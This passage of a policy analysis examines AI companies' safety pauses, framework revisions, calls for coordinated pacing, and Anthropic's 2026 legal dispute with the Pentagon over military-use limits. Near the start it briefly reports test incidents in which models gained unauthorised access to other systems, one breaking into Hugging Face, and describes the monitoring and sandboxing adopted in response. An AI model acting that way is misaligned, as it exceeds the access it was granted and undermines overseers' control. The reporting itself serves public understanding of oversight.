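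The pause was also short. It lasted two weeks, while Anthropic, a rival, released two versions of its leading model, Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, twelve weeks apart. OpenAI's willingness to pause for two weeks is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about whether the company would pause for six months.

### Anthropic paused as well

Anthropic had also paused some work, as it later disclosed. In July it had reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests. In one, an outside tester had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. Anthropic then stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*. It also paused the riskier parts of its reinforcement learning on those models for several weeks. Most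 of this training has resumed, but some high-risk parts still needed manual review or better monitoring when Anthropic published its account.

The company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing new features. Each team had to meet security conditions before its members could return to their old jobs. This may have hurt the company's ability to compete for customers more than the training pause did, because rivals could keep adding features in the meantime.

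Anthropic told Axios that it had paused some training to gain time for real-time monitoring and stronger sandboxes. It did not cite its promises about competitors, which cover only highly capable models, as the reason. It therefore slowed down without relying on the kind of promise it had weakened in February. A company can be more cautious than its published commitments suggest, as well as less, particularly just after an accident.

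These pauses are still much weaker evidence than a long delay would be. Neither company stopped developing models altogether, and because both had disclosed similar incidents in July, each could expect the other to be busy with repairs. Freedman thought the length and strength of such efforts would depend partly on "market pressures" and partly on how hard it is for a company to verify that its models behave as intended.

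### OpenAI's unfinished rewrite

OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its framework too. According to Axios, most of the framework dates from 2023, when many of the dangers it describes were theoretical. OpenAI said it wanted the new version to cover training as well as release and to reflect what future models could do.

OpenAI's rewrite could make its rules stricter, since the old ones had not led it to monitor the model that broke into Hugging Face. It could also loosen them, as Anthropic's rewrite loosened its rules on delays. OpenAI was revising the document just as its models reached the highest level in it, when strict rules would be most expensive to keep.

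OpenAI does not appear to have published a replacement for its Preparedness Framework by early December 2026. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which it published on 18 November, explains how it uses sandboxes, monitoring and other safeguards from training to release. In May, it published a separate framework to show how it complies with new laws in California and the European Union. When announcing that framework, OpenAI (2026) said that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. Until the new version appears, outsiders cannot tell whether it will keep the clause about careless rivals.

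### Asking for a common pace

After the break-in at Hugging Face, the public letter Pacing the Frontier called for countries to coordinate the speed of AI development. Fortune describes the signatories as leading safety experts, while Axios says the leading AI companies signed it together. Pachocki told reporters it was important to start building tools for coordinating pace "across labs and across countries". Anthropic wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" as soon as possible.

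These requests support Anthropic's explanation for weakening its promise. The AI company employees who signed the petition described earlier also thought that no company could slow down alone. The pauses show that a company can stop for two weeks, but the claim is more plausible for a delay long enough to let a rival take the lead.

Anthropic's adjectives also point to the main obstacles, which are antitrust law and the difficulty of checking on rivals. The word "pacing" is vague. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that it should mean giving companies enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, either by choice or because they have to, rather than a fixed delay. That makes sense technically because nobody knows in advance how long a safety problem will take to solve. But without a fixed delay or an agreed standard, outsiders cannot easily tell when a company has gone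 too fast.

### How companies have kept earlier promises

AI companies have made many voluntary promises that did not mention rivals. In 2023, for example, leading developers made commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and sharing information. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide based on these commitments to grade each company on what it had publicly disclosed. They found large differences between companies and especially poor scores for protecting model weights from theft. The method can't distinguish a company that broke its promise from one that kept it without saying so, and companies have good reason to keep some security measures secret. But companies also have little reason to trust a rival's promise if nobody can check it.

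In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed some small failures of its own. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It judged the risk minimal, and its new policy extended the time allowed between rounds from three months to six, arguing that tight deadlines led to rushed tests. The disclosure is a good sign, but the policy change also shows how easily a company can extend a deadline it set for itself and missed.

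The chemical industry has a longer record of self-regulation. Its trade association started the Responsible Care scheme after the deadly 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of the scheme with other chemical companies, using the toxic emissions that American factories had to report to the government. Members did not reduce their pollution faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested that they reduced it more slowly. Dirtier companies were also more likely to join, perhaps because they had more to gain from a better reputation. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties.

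Unlike the companies in Responsible Care, each AI company writes its own framework, so outsiders can compare the text with what that company does, and a trade association's average cannot conceal a careless company. But the penalties are just as weak. Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, and the reviewers check whether it followed its main procedures rather than whether the results were safe. Its board can change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees the company's mission.

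California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks. These laws might strengthen developers' safety promises, but so far Anthropic and OpenAI have both responded by writing separate documents for legal compliance. Each company can therefore revise its more ambitious voluntary promises without changing the ones it has made to regulators.

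## When a government buyer demands that restrictions be dropped

In early 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, told Anthropic to remove its last limits on military use of Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government then tried to stop every federal agency and every military supplier from doing business with the company.

### Earlier changes at OpenAI and Google

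Two of Anthropic's main rivals had already loosened their rules on military work. In January 2024, OpenAI replaced its ban on all military uses with a narrower ban on using its products to harm people or develop weapons. It said it wanted clearer rules and that some national security work fitted its mission. As an example, it cited a project with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to secure open-source software. The old wording might have ruled out this project.

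In 2018, after employees protested against its work on drone footage for the Pentagon, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It removed both promises in February 2025. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead.

OpenAI presented its change as correcting a rule that was too broad, and the DARPA project is a fair example of harmless work that the rule seemed to block. Google cited competition between countries rather than companies. Neither company said a customer had asked for the change, though both changes made it easier to sell to the Pentagon.

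### Anthropic's last two limits

In July 2025 Anthropic won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. In February 2026 it was the only AI developer whose models were available in the military's classified systems, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Industry Developments* (2026). Its terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These details, and most of what is known about the negotiations, come from the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California.

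In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be disastrous. He also argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

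The Pentagon had a practical objection. Emil Michael, the official who led the negotiations, said Anthropic would have required the military to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the limits. It would be very hard for a commander to plan an operation that depended on such a call. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation, although Amodei told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use.

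Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk and stop other agencies and military partners from working with it. He said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Together, the threats treated Anthropic as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

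Amodei refused on 26 February. Anthropic had weakened its promise to pause development that same month, citing competitors. It may have weakened the promise but kept the two limits because a long pause could have made it fall behind the leading developers, whereas keeping the limits initially seemed likely to lose it one customer.

President Trump responded on 27 February by ordering every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Within days, the Treasury, the State Department and others were removing Claude. CTV News' *Anthropic vows court fight in Pentagon row* reports that no US company had publicly received the supply-chain label before.

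### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an agreement with the Pentagon that same day. The table compares the limits Anthropic insisted on with those in OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* and in the list of "red lines" that OpenAI (2026) published with it.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| General rule | Would drop most restrictions, but not the two below | "All lawful purposes", consistent with the law and with safety and oversight protocols |
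| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No mass domestic surveillance |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No directing of autonomous weapons systems |
| Other decisions | No further limit in dispute | No high-stakes automated decisions, such as "social credit" |
| Enforcement | Contract only | Contract, plus a cloud-only service with OpenAI's own classifiers |

The two lists are similar, though OpenAI's is slightly longer. The companies differ more on uses that are legal but arguably cross a red line. Suppose an agency can lawfully buy location records for millions of Americans and wants a model to trace their movements. Anthropic meant its limit to apply even to legal surveillance. Whether OpenAI's ban would apply depends on how it fits with a clause that allows all lawful purposes. Altman wrote that the Pentagon already "reflects" OpenAI's principles "in law and policy",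 which suggests that the limits largely follow existing rules. If so, they may give little protection where those rules are weak or change.

OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. The claim is plausible with respect to enforcement, because Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude and had no technical way to enforce its terms, while OpenAI can run and update classifiers on its own service. OpenAI also keeps its models off "edge devices", which are computers in the field, such as those on a drone. This makes it harder to build autonomous weapons with its models, though a weapon with a network connection could presumably still take instructions from a model in the cloud.

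Outsiders cannot check how well these safeguards work. The article *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings* criticizes OpenAI for offering no proof. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in a leaked memo to his staff, but he was writing about a rival that had just signed a deal with his company's customer.

OpenAI asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to all AI companies and told the government that Anthropic should not receive the supply-chain label, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Inside OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal and the Three Red Lines on Military AI*. OpenAI was not simply trying to push Anthropic out, but its agreement gave the Pentagon another supplier just as the department was breaking with Anthropic. Hegseth had told Amodei that he had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns.

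### What the refusal cost Anthropic

The Pentagon agreement was worth at most about $100 million a year, but the punishment put far more revenue at risk. Anthropic told the court that if all the government's measures took effect, it would lose 50–100% of its defence-related revenue and "multiple billions of dollars" of its 2026 revenue. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract had already replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers had contacted Anthropic with concerns about being associated with it.

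Anthropic sounded much calmer when addressing its customers. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of them, because it covered only the use of Claude as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. The two accounts are compatible, since Hegseth's announcement had gone much further than the formal designation. But Anthropic also had reason to reassure customers and to emphasise its losses in court.

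Downloads of the Claude app rose after the refusal, so it may have brought in some consumers. Replacing $100 million a year would take about 417,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month for a full year, and a surge in downloads could conceivably bring in that many. Replacing $2 billion a year would take more than eight million.

The new users may have come for reasons other than the limits. Some may have wanted to protest against the Trump administration, and Anthropic was already attracting attention that winter. According to Cravath, Anthropic's coding product had record growth in January, and in February the company ran a Super Bowl advert mocking OpenAI's decision to show adverts.

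Anthropic's revenue also grew after the dispute, and the government cited this growth in court as evidence that its actions had not damaged the company's reputation. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the case in San Francisco, gave the argument little weight because she had suspended the measures on 26 March. The later figures therefore cover a period when the court was protecting Anthropic from most of the punishment.

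For the same reason, they are poor evidence that refusing was good for business. Demand for Claude as a coding tool was also growing before the dispute began. A better test would compare spending by customers with and without defence contracts, before and after 27 February. Anthropic could run this test, but outsiders do not have the data.

### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company challenged him in two courts. It has won in one and lost in the other.

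On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled mostly in Anthropic's favour. The law at issue concerns the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or otherwise subvert a military system. The government's only rationale was a four-page memo that Michael wrote after the announcements of 27 February. In it, he warned that Anthropic might disable Claude mid-operation, but the government later stopped relying on that claim because Anthropic has no access to a model once the military has installed it. Michael had also emailed Amodei the day after the formal designation that they were "very close" to a deal.

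Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it and had denied the company a chance to respond first. She set aside this designation and blocked both the government-wide ban and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier.

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The case concerns a 2018 law on the security of government supply chains. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this law covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product so that it fails to work. The majority held that good intentions are no defence. Even if Anthropic has no off switch, it trains every new version of Claude, and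 the military will need new versions.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law's other terms, such as "sabotage", show that "manipulate" means deliberate deception, and that Anthropic had been open about its limits. *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) also criticises the majority for relying on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling.

The two laws define the risk differently, so Anthropic could win under one and lose under the other without the rulings contradicting each other. But the courts did disagree about the government's motive. Lin found that the government was retaliating for Anthropic's public statements, while the D.C. Circuit found that it was responding to the rejected contract term.

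The designation under the 2018 law therefore remains in force, but the wider bans do not. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

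The surviving designation may affect more business than it formally covers. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* quotes lawyers who suggest contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. A contractor that uses Claude for both military and civilian work might find it simpler to drop Claude than to keep the two kinds of work separate.

### Market pressure or state power?

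The dispute began as ordinary market pressure. A large customer wanted fewer restrictions, and Anthropic gave up most of them to keep the customer. Similarly, in 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon switch providers, and if it had then ended its contract and bought from OpenAI instead, that would have been market pressure too.

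A private customer cannot order a company's other customers to leave or force the company to supply it. Lin called the government's actions "sovereign power, not contractual power". The sums support her description, since Anthropic stood to lose at least ten times the value of the whole two-year agreement.

The surviving designation is harder to classify. The Pentagon has good reason to control what goes into its own systems, including parts that contractors build. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that the military cannot depend on a supplier that reserves control over lawful operations. This is a strong argument for choosing another supplier, but a much weaker one for barring a company from unrelated business, especially when the Pentagon could test each version of Claude before using it.

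If the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, it could make restrictions more expensive for every company that sells to the military. In the two-firm game with L at 20, a company is better off by 5 if it keeps its limit, whatever its rival does. A government penalty of more than 5 for keeping the limit would make dropping it the better choice, even if no other customer objects to the limit. Henderson warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI may also be exposed, because it can change its classifiers while the military is using its service, which gives it more direct control than Anthropic had.

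Government pressure can also favour tighter limits. In June 2026 the same administration used export controls on Claude Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by tightening its cyber restrictions. Officials also kept working with Anthropic after labelling it a risk. In April they discussed using its restricted Mythos model, and according to news reports cited in Lin's order, the National Security Agency and NASA had begun to deploy it. A company with a less capable model would probably have found it harder to refuse the government's demand.

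Anthropic's refusal did less to limit what the military could do, because the Pentagon could turn to other suppliers. Employees of OpenAI and Google, writing in a personal capacity, supported Anthropic in court, but OpenAI still supplied the Pentagon. Whether the military uses AI for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons now depends more on the law and on how its remaining suppliers enforce their terms than on the two limits Anthropic kept.
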